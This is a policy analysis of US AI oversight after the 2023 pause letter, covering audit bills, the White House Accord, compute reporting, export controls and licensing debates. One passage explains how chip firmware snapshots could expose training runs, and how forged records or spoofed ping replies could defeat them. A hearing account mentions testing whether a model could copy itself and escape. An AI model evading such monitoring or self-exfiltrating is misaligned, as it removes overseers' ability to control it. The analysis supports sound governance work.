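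Under the bill, an annual auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. It could lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended sufficient fixes that the developer failed to make. It would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over the wording first. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier some reason to be accommodating. Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

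A developer could release a model without a favourable report. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order to restrict the model. If a developer ignored a less serious weakness, the pressure to fix it would come mainly from the report itself.

The bill is also much narrower than FLI's proposal. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. A credit-scoring program that discriminates against thousands of borrowers would not meet this definition. Broadband Breakfast reports that Bogen and her co-authors have criticised industry's audit proposals for focusing on catastrophic risks, which may miss harms to civil rights. They also warn of "regulatory moats", rules that only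 established companies can afford to follow. The bill's spending thresholds reduce that danger by exempting small developers from the audits.

OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill on 15 September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. That is a notable change from its earlier promise to arrange its own red-teaming. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. OpenAI may prefer one federal rule to several different state ones. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, federal audits would start around the time Illinois had planned its first.

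The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill from that summer had reached the House floor. The act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but by early December lawmakers had not agreed on the main elements of a law or on whether it should override state rules, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

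### The White House Accord

Trump preferred to rely on a promise from the companies, and on 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on its models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

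The outside auditor is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended" (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). As in Illinois, a company could satisfy the auditor by properly running weak controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

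The accord is still more demanding than the commitments of July 2023, which covered testing before release. Under the accord, an auditor would also examine how the company monitors a model during training, and would report to directors who can overrule the engineers. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. She was more hopeful about federal legislation than she had been a year earlier.

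In May 2023 Sam Altman recommended compulsory independent audits to a Senate subcommittee, but the proposal advanced no further that year. Weaker measures were adopted: companies voluntarily accepted outside red-teaming in July, and in October the president ordered the largest developers to report their test results. By December 2026 a federal bill included compulsory audits, six companies had voluntarily accepted outside auditors, and one state had enacted an audit requirement that was not yet in effect.

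## Oversight of computing power

An auditor can examine a model only if its developer discloses it. FLI's second recommendation, on access to compute, would have helped governments find large training runs even if no one reported them. The US government has since adopted parts of the recommendation for foreign customers. As of December 2026, it still did not limit how much compute an American company could use to train a model in the United States.

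### Why FLI chose compute

The Future of Life Institute argued that governments can monitor compute more easily than the talent, data or algorithms used to build a model. Researchers change jobs, and anyone can copy a dataset or method without leaving a trace. But thousands of specialised chips have to come from a seller, and they need a building, cooling and a large power supply.

Few companies can make such chips. The Harvard researcher Yonadav Shavit (2023) wrote in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that fewer than two dozen factories in the world can make them. FLI cited his paper for the most technical part of its plan.

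FLI's last reason was that compute largely tracks what a general-purpose model can do, "as well as the magnitude of its risks". The claim about risk is weaker, because a small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen more than a much larger chatbot would. President Biden later set a separate, lower compute threshold for such models.

### Risk assessments and customer checks

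FLI proposed making access to compute conditional on a risk assessment with a detailed plan for reducing risks, including those that arise when other companies build products on the model. Governments would monitor how data centres in their territory used chips.

FLI also wanted everyone who sells high-performance chips in volume or rents out a lot of cloud computing to make know-your-customer checks, like those a bank makes before it opens an account. The checks were meant to close two gaps. The export controls of October 2022 required a licence only for certain destinations, so the government might not notice a company assembling a huge cluster inside the United States. And Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips were renting them from cloud providers.

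Checking a customer's identity does not reveal what the customer is computing. A cloud provider might confirm that its client is a pharmaceutical firm without knowing whether the firm is modelling proteins or training a language model. FLI therefore also asked for chips with firmware (built-in low-level software) that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.

### How a chip could expose a training run

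Shavit designed his system for two parties that don't trust each other, such as a regulator and a company, or two governments. It works as follows:

1. At random moments the firmware freezes a chip briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash, a short code computed from the copy that would change if anyone altered it. The timing has to be random, or the owner could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.
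2. The developer keeps a record of every training run: the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and versions of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the training record that leads to that snapshot. The verifier reruns a few short stretches of the training, from one saved version to the next, and compares the results. They need to match only closely, because chips introduce small random differences.
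5. If the record holds up, the verifier can add up the compute and check whether the run obeyed the rules.

The reruns would take place on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the developer would not have to hand over its data or model.

Inspectors would not have to look at many chips to catch a very large run. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips passes it, then uses 4,030 of the chips for another year to do the same amount of calculation again. A chip picked at random has a 4% chance of being one of the 4,030. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it took at least one in the last 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that 60 inspections over the year all miss is

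(1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 10%.

If the limit were set at GPT-3's level, the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year, because a handful of chips could complete a prohibited training run. This would make the falling cap that Yudkowsky wanted even harder to police. For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

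Nobody yet has a secure method for the most important step, which is proving that a training record is the original and not a forgery made to fit the snapshot. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods designed for an easier version of the problem, and a government might be willing to pay twice the cost of a training run to hide it. The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some of their chips.

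Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The system would miss small training runs, and once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it undetected. FLI also promised more than Shavit did when it used the word "alert". In the example above, inspectors find the run within a month of its end. To catch a run in progress, they would have to set the limit lower and inspect more chips.

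### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden adopted the simplest part of FLI's idea, finding out which companies are training which models. Section 4.2 of his order, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth of that. Companies had to describe current and planned training, say who held the finished model's parameters, explain how they protected both from theft, and submit their red-team results.

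Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second by the figure Shavit uses, so the threshold was equivalent to roughly 100,000 of them. Such a cluster would take eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40%.

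Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a model that exceeded the limit and could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Neither requirement would apply to American customers.

Developers had to report large training runs to the government, but they did not need its approval. This requirement was much weaker than making access to computing power conditional on a risk assessment, but it was the first federal duty placed on companies simply for training a large general-purpose model.

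### Whom the limit caught

GPT-4, the model that prompted the letter, was trained with an estimated one-fifth or so of the compute in the order's reporting threshold, so it would not have been reportable. The other 2023 models would not have been either. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for every model except Llama 3.1, for which it uses Meta's published figure.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Compared with the 10²⁶ limit |
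|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | about 4 times |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | about 6 × 10²⁵ | about 60% |

If the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4 onwards, a run would have crossed the limit within a year of GPT-4's release. The first model to cross it, Grok 3, came out nearly two years after GPT-4, when Trump had already revoked the order.

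But companies had to report training as well as finished models. Elon Musk, xAI's owner and a signatory of the letter, said in early January 2025 that the main stage of training was complete for Grok 3, the first model clearly over the limit. xAI should therefore have been reporting the training while the order was still in force. Whether it did is not public, because the law keeps such reports confidential.

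### Two unfinished rules

Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the leading developers on 26 January 2024. It then tried to make reporting routine with a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 11 September. Every quarter, companies would have had to declare any training run or cluster above the limits, including those they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent them detailed questions to answer within 30 days. A company that dropped below the limits would have had to file seven reports confirming that nothing had changed.

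The Defense Production Act was an awkward legal basis for the reports. It lets the government collect information to judge whether American industry can support national defence, so Commerce had to justify asking about safety tests on the grounds that the armed forces might one day depend on these models, whereas FLI had been concerned with the general public. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order three months later. The Act is still in force, so a later president could require the reports again without asking Congress.

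Commerce proposed its rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) describes requirements for American providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report certain AI training. The rule had a better chance of surviving the revocation because, as the National Law Review (2024) noted, it also implemented an order on foreign hackers that Trump had signed in January 2021. But Commerce appears never to have finished it. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) records nothing after the comment period ended in April 2024.

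### Export controls after 2022

Washington has been much more willing to restrict compute abroad. In October 2023 it tightened its 2022 chip export controls, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the original limits. In the Biden administration's last days, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The rule would also have controlled the export of some models' parameters, again using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

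Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Deciding what would follow it took another year and a half. The Commerce Department sent a draft replacement for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, the administration allowed case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line.

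The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule replaced most of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other countries. The rule treats subsidiaries with a Chinese parent the same way. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

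"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also takes account of how precise the calculations are. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In a year at full speed, 750 of them could perform

750 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations,

slightly more than GPT-4's training took. At 40% of full speed they would need over two years. So a Chinese company can still rent enough compute abroad without a licence to train a GPT-4, very slowly, but not a current frontier model.

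This uses know-your-customer checks to close much of the rental gap that FLI pointed out in April 2023. An exporter must keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers compute that reaches a Chinese company indirectly through a middleman.

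Two weaknesses remain. The licence applies to chips that leave the United States, so the rule doesn't seem to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to the same Chinese customers. The unfinished cloud rule of 2024 would at least have required the provider to identify those customers. The new rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce used to advise that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over the practice. Congress has not passed that bill.

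### Tracking where the chips are

A licence is of little use if someone can resell the chips to a forbidden buyer. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from July, would accept several methods: regular on-site inspections, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, or location checks by "ping".

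In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip. Without the key, another machine nearer the server could reply in the chip's place.

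The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying where chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though software that a willing customer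 installs is easier to build than a check that a smuggler can't defeat.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill gained more support in November, after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill in the annual defence act. The defence act has passed every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but it had not yet done so. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

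A location check does not show what a chip computes, and the act would give nobody a way to switch off a stolen chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, which would have to verify the licence before going online. That would be closer to FLI's idea of chips that help enforce the rules, though even a licensed chip could be used in an unauthorised training run.

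### The limit in state law

Trump revoked Biden's order, but later legislation uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than that amount of computation. New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois audit law and the FRONTIER Act also use this figure. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which GPT-4 would have exceeded.

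| Measure | Limit | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Reports to Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed "systemic risk", with duties to test and report | In force; these duties began August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety information and incident reports | In force |
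| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Remote-access export rule | 12 million units of processing performance for one restricted company | Licence | In force; comments open until January 2027 |

The American training limits determine which companies have to publish and report. None of them stops a training run or puts conditions on access to chips. The export rule is the only American measure in the table that requires prior permission, and it applies to chips abroad.

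### Better methods and longer thinking

Critics of these limits argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. They have good evidence. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each fragment of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so by the usual rule of thumb it took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

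DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a sixth of the computing power estimated for GPT-4 and a thirtieth of the American limit of 10²⁶ operations. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's improved successor to GPT-4. The limit was therefore already failing to mark a fixed level of danger.

A common reply is that the limit is meant to catch whichever models are at the frontier, where nobody yet knows what a model will be able to do. Better methods help the largest laboratories too, and a company that can do more with each chip has a reason to use all its chips. Shavit therefore expected the training runs of greatest concern to stay large. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5, apparently because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises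 on problems and learns from the results. If both estimates are right, OpenAI's best model of 2025 was below the limit.

Legislators can count the computing power used after initial training. California's SB 53 adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages.

Compute used when a model runs is harder to oversee. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, models have often given better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and training totals don't include that work. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a fragment of text. If it writes 100,000 fragments of reasoning before it answers, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and it could do this five billion times before reaching 10²⁶. A user can therefore get a noticeably stronger system with too little additional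 compute for a regulator to notice.

Running many copies at once still takes a lot of chips, and a limit on computing capacity applies whether the chips are training a model or running one. The cluster limit in Biden's order worked this way, and so does the export rule of November 2026. The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but adds thresholds for revenue and spending on AI, which are harder to stay below by using a clever method. Dario Amodei's proposed law would use capability instead of compute, but a regulator can measure capability only once there is a model to test.

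Large training runs still mattered in 2026. When OpenAI and Anthropic decided to slow down that year, OpenAI held back its largest planned run and Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model. A compute limit is still an easy way to decide which companies should answer questions, because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. It is a poor guide to which models are safe, and any fixed number becomes less useful for both purposes over time. As chips get cheaper, it covers more companies far from the frontier, while better methods let more capable models fall below it. Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the limits regularly, but the order lasted less than fifteen months and the original figures never changed. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to revise the state's definition of a frontier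 model.

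## A federal AI agency and licences for developers

A compute limit can identify which developers to question, but an official still has to question them and be able to act on their answers. In March 2023 no federal official had that job. FLI's third recommendation was for every country to set up an AI agency to bring expertise together and reduce the risk of a patchwork of rules. By that autumn FLI also wanted developers to need a licence from such an agency before releasing a powerful model.

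### Korinek's AI Control Council

FLI took its design for a federal AI agency from the economist Anton Korinek, who had proposed an "AI Control Council" in December 2021, about a year before chatbots became widely known. His article, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, published by Brookings, was about Facebook. Leaked documents had shown that the company's recommendation system, which chooses the posts people see, was very good at holding their attention but also did harm, for instance to the mental health of teenage girls.

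Korinek separated two problems. Direct control is getting an AI system to do what its operator wants. Social control is making sure that what the operator wants is acceptable to everyone else. Facebook had some trouble with the first, but most of the damage came from a system that did its job well. Better engineering would not have fixed that, so Korinek wanted a regulator with four powers:

- **Setting the threshold.** The council would decide which systems to oversee, going by their size, the compute behind them or the number of people they reach.
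- **Requiring impact assessments.** A company would have to report on the harms its system might cause, and the council could run its own audits and experiments. The maker of a biomedical tool might have to assess whether it could help create new pathogens, and the maker of a language model whether it could manipulate consumers.
- **Enforcement.** If an assessment revealed a risk, the council could order the company to reduce it and check that it did.
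- **Publishing the lessons.** Consumers, workers and other developers would learn what to look out for.

The Future of Life Institute also recommended compulsory records of safety incidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person. An agency could use these records to notice when police forces using different products were making the same kind of mistake.

Korinek did not want the council to take over from existing regulators. If a self-driving car crashed, the road safety agency would stay in charge and the council would lend it expertise. The council would step in where an effect was new or involved several agencies. He imagined a social network showing gloomy posts to stockbrokers to push share prices down. The council would investigate such a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

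Neither Korinek in 2021 nor FLI in April 2023 proposed licensing AI developers. A company would not have needed permission from Korinek's council to train or release a model, but the council could have intervened after an assessment found a problem. Korinek did compare his council to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approve aircraft and reactor designs before they can be used.

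### Registration and licences

People in this debate often use the word "licence" without specifying what a developer would need one for. A government could require developers to register, which only obliges them to tell officials what they are doing. It could also require them to get permission before training a model, or before releasing one.

| Requirement | When it applies | What officials can do | What gets past them |
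|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Before or during training | Learn who is training what | Any model, however dangerous, if its developer has reported it |
| Licence to train | Before the training run | Forbid the run | A dangerous model that looked harmless on paper |
| Licence to release | After training, before public use | Keep the model off the market | A model that the developer uses internally, or that someone steals |

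Only a licence to train could enforce a pause like the one in FLI's letter. It is also the hardest kind to administer, because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. A licence to release would let them test the model itself, but only after it had been trained.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

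Five weeks after FLI's paper, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing in *Transcript* the same day.

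Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would first create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take those licences away. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* also reported the quoted wording. The agency would set safety tests that a model had to pass before deployment, including whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

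When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where to set the threshold for licensing, Altman said that an amount of compute would be easiest to use, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were meant for the much more powerful models that might follow, not for existing ones, so GPT-4 would not need one.

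Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organisation that would review AI products before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs before they go on sale, and that could recall them afterwards. Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and she thought existing agencies could start immediately. Lindsey Graham replied, "We don't have an agency," and pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence. Montgomery acknowledged under questioning that some AI tools might need a licence.

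According to Pillsbury, the senators who backed an agency included Graham, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Hawley was doubtful because he thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and he preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

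Hawley also asked about the pause. Marcus had signed FLI's letter, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally", and that he would hold back mass deployment until developers could make a good case for safety. Altman thought safety standards that a model must meet before training made more sense than a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker said nobody was going to pause. Within two months of the letter, senators from both parties had set aside its main demand and were seriously discussing an agency, one of the reforms it had listed.

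It was still only talk. Fortune (2023) reported that day that there was no immediate sign of Congress writing sweeping new rules.

### A commission and a framework

The first bill to come out of this interest was the National AI Commission Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced on 20 June 2023. It would have created a commission of 20 members, half chosen by each party, to review how the government oversees AI and recommend any new structures it might need. Lieu, a Democrat with a degree in computer science, had announced the idea in January, before the letter, and FLI cited his plan in its April paper as a step towards an agency. Congress did not pass the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

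In July, Graham and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren proposed licensing in a bill, but their commission would have licensed the largest online platforms, run by companies like Facebook and Amazon. The bill would not have covered a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

Blumenthal and Hawley made the proposal closest to what the witnesses had described. Their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", released on 8 September 2023, is a one-page outline whose first heading calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with the body. To hold a licence, a developer would need to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would be subject to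 strict conflict-of-interest rules, which address part of the objection Hawley raised in May. Another heading covers companies' liability for harm.

The two senators named GPT-4, which went further than Altman had suggested. But they did not say how safe a model had to be, or whether a developer with all the right procedures could still be refused a licence. They never introduced the whole framework as a bill.

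### FLI adopts licensing

In April, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for certificates from accredited private auditors. On 21 September, shortly before the proposed six-month pause would have ended, FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) said its policy recommendations now included registration for large concentrations of computing hardware and licences for deployment. Developers would get a licence only by proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". For details, FLI linked to the April paper, which did not include licences.

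In April, FLI had not said who would decide which risks were tolerable. Licensing gives that decision to a public official. The auditors who grant certificates are usually private firms working for clients, whereas a government can refuse or revoke a licence and has to answer for the result.

Altman had called for licences four months before FLI's press release, and Blumenthal and Hawley had published their outline two weeks before it. FLI seems to have changed its wording to fit a proposal that already had sponsors in the Senate, so on this issue Washington probably influenced FLI rather than the other way round.

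Tegmark set out the fullest version on 24 October, for one of the closed forums on AI that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was holding. In Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, he asked for all three kinds of control:

- Companies would register when they bought or rented large amounts of computing hardware, and when they carried out large training runs.
- Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, would need an audit and a licence before deployment. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable.
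- Nobody would get a licence to develop "uncontrollable" AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability at almost every mental task, until it was "absolutely certain" that there were adequate safeguards.

A central federal authority would oversee general-purpose AI. Tegmark left most narrow AI, such as systems used in banks or hospitals, to the agencies that already supervised those industries, much as Korinek had.

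In 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 members, sent eight members of Congress an open letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. It supported a tiered federal licensing regime like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A developer would have to show that its system was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evaluators would look for bias and discrimination as well as help with weapons of mass destruction, so the licence was also meant to satisfy people worried about present harms.

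The two organisations asked for three policies to go with it:

1. a federal body to run the licensing, similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration
2. American leadership in setting international rules, with China at the table and binding agreements as the aim
3. a larger role for civil society, academics and the public in making AI policy, so that industry did not dominate

The comparison with the highway agency is poor because the agency doesn't license new cars. Manufacturers certify that their own models meet federal standards before selling them, and the agency later tests some cars and can order recalls. If the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to prove safety before release, the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration was the better model, and Tegmark had cited both the day before.

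The joint letter also left out Tegmark's ban on developing uncontrollable systems. Its proposal would have controlled only deployment, so a laboratory could have trained any system. FLI signed the letter seven months after asking for a halt to training.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 five days later. It required developers to report the largest training runs, which is registration, but not to obtain a licence of either kind. He could hardly have included a licence, because the Defense Production Act let him demand information but no statute gave an agency authority to approve AI models. The following January, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) still called for stronger oversight of the most advanced systems.

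### Would licences protect the big companies?

When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Marcus mentioned regulatory capture. He said that if the rules are so burdensome that only large companies can follow them, an agency can appear to be doing something while mostly keeping small competitors out. The head of the leading AI company was asking for licences, which added to this concern.

If a licence application cost $5 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, it would add 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train and double the cost of one that took $5 million. Altman's answer was to set the threshold high enough that start-ups, independent researchers and open projects would never reach it. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. This works as long as the threshold keeps up with the technology, but the companies that would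 gain most from a badly placed threshold also have the most people to lobby over it.

Altman's later conduct doesn't fit the theory that he wanted licences to keep out competitors. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, as The Washington Post reported. By then OpenAI was larger and better able to pay for compliance than in 2023, and an incumbent that expected licensing to protect it would have kept asking for it. Perhaps he had come to think that licences would hold OpenAI back more than its rivals, or perhaps asking for them had carried little risk while no law was likely to pass.

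In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or make things worse, by concentrating power in a few hands. He favoured openness and thought that society also needs the means to defend itself. A licence to release does concentrate power in this way, because if officials refuse one, the public can't use the model, but the laboratory that built it still can, and so perhaps can the government. Licensing therefore also needs rules on internal use, which the joint letter did not mention.

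### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anybody can run and modify the models. After that, these developers can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the models.

Tegmark concluded that a licence should come with limits on publishing weights, since publication can't be undone. He also wanted developers to keep monitoring a system for as long as people used it, as drug makers do with side effects. A developer that released its weights could not meet that condition. For models powerful enough to need a licence, his plan would therefore come close to a ban on open release.

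That is a real loss, because outside researchers study open models in ways that a company's online service doesn't allow. How much limits would improve safety depends on what other countries do. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of V3 from China. An American agency could forbid American companies to offer such a model, but it could not withdraw the published weights. The case for limits is stronger when nobody anywhere has published an equally dangerous model, but such periods have tended to be short.

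### What drug approval can and can't teach

Marcus and Tegmark both used the FDA as a comparison, which is useful partly because of where it fails. A drug company spends years testing its product in trials on people, then submits the evidence, and may sell the drug only if officials find that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular condition. The FDA currently aims to review a standard application within about ten months of accepting it, or six for a priority one.

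AI companies release major models far more often than that. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo eight months after GPT-4. But Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, so a government review lasting a few months need not have delayed it if the two had run at the same time. Frequent small updates would be harder to license. The agency could require a new licence only for substantial changes, and the FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get certain future changes approved in advance.

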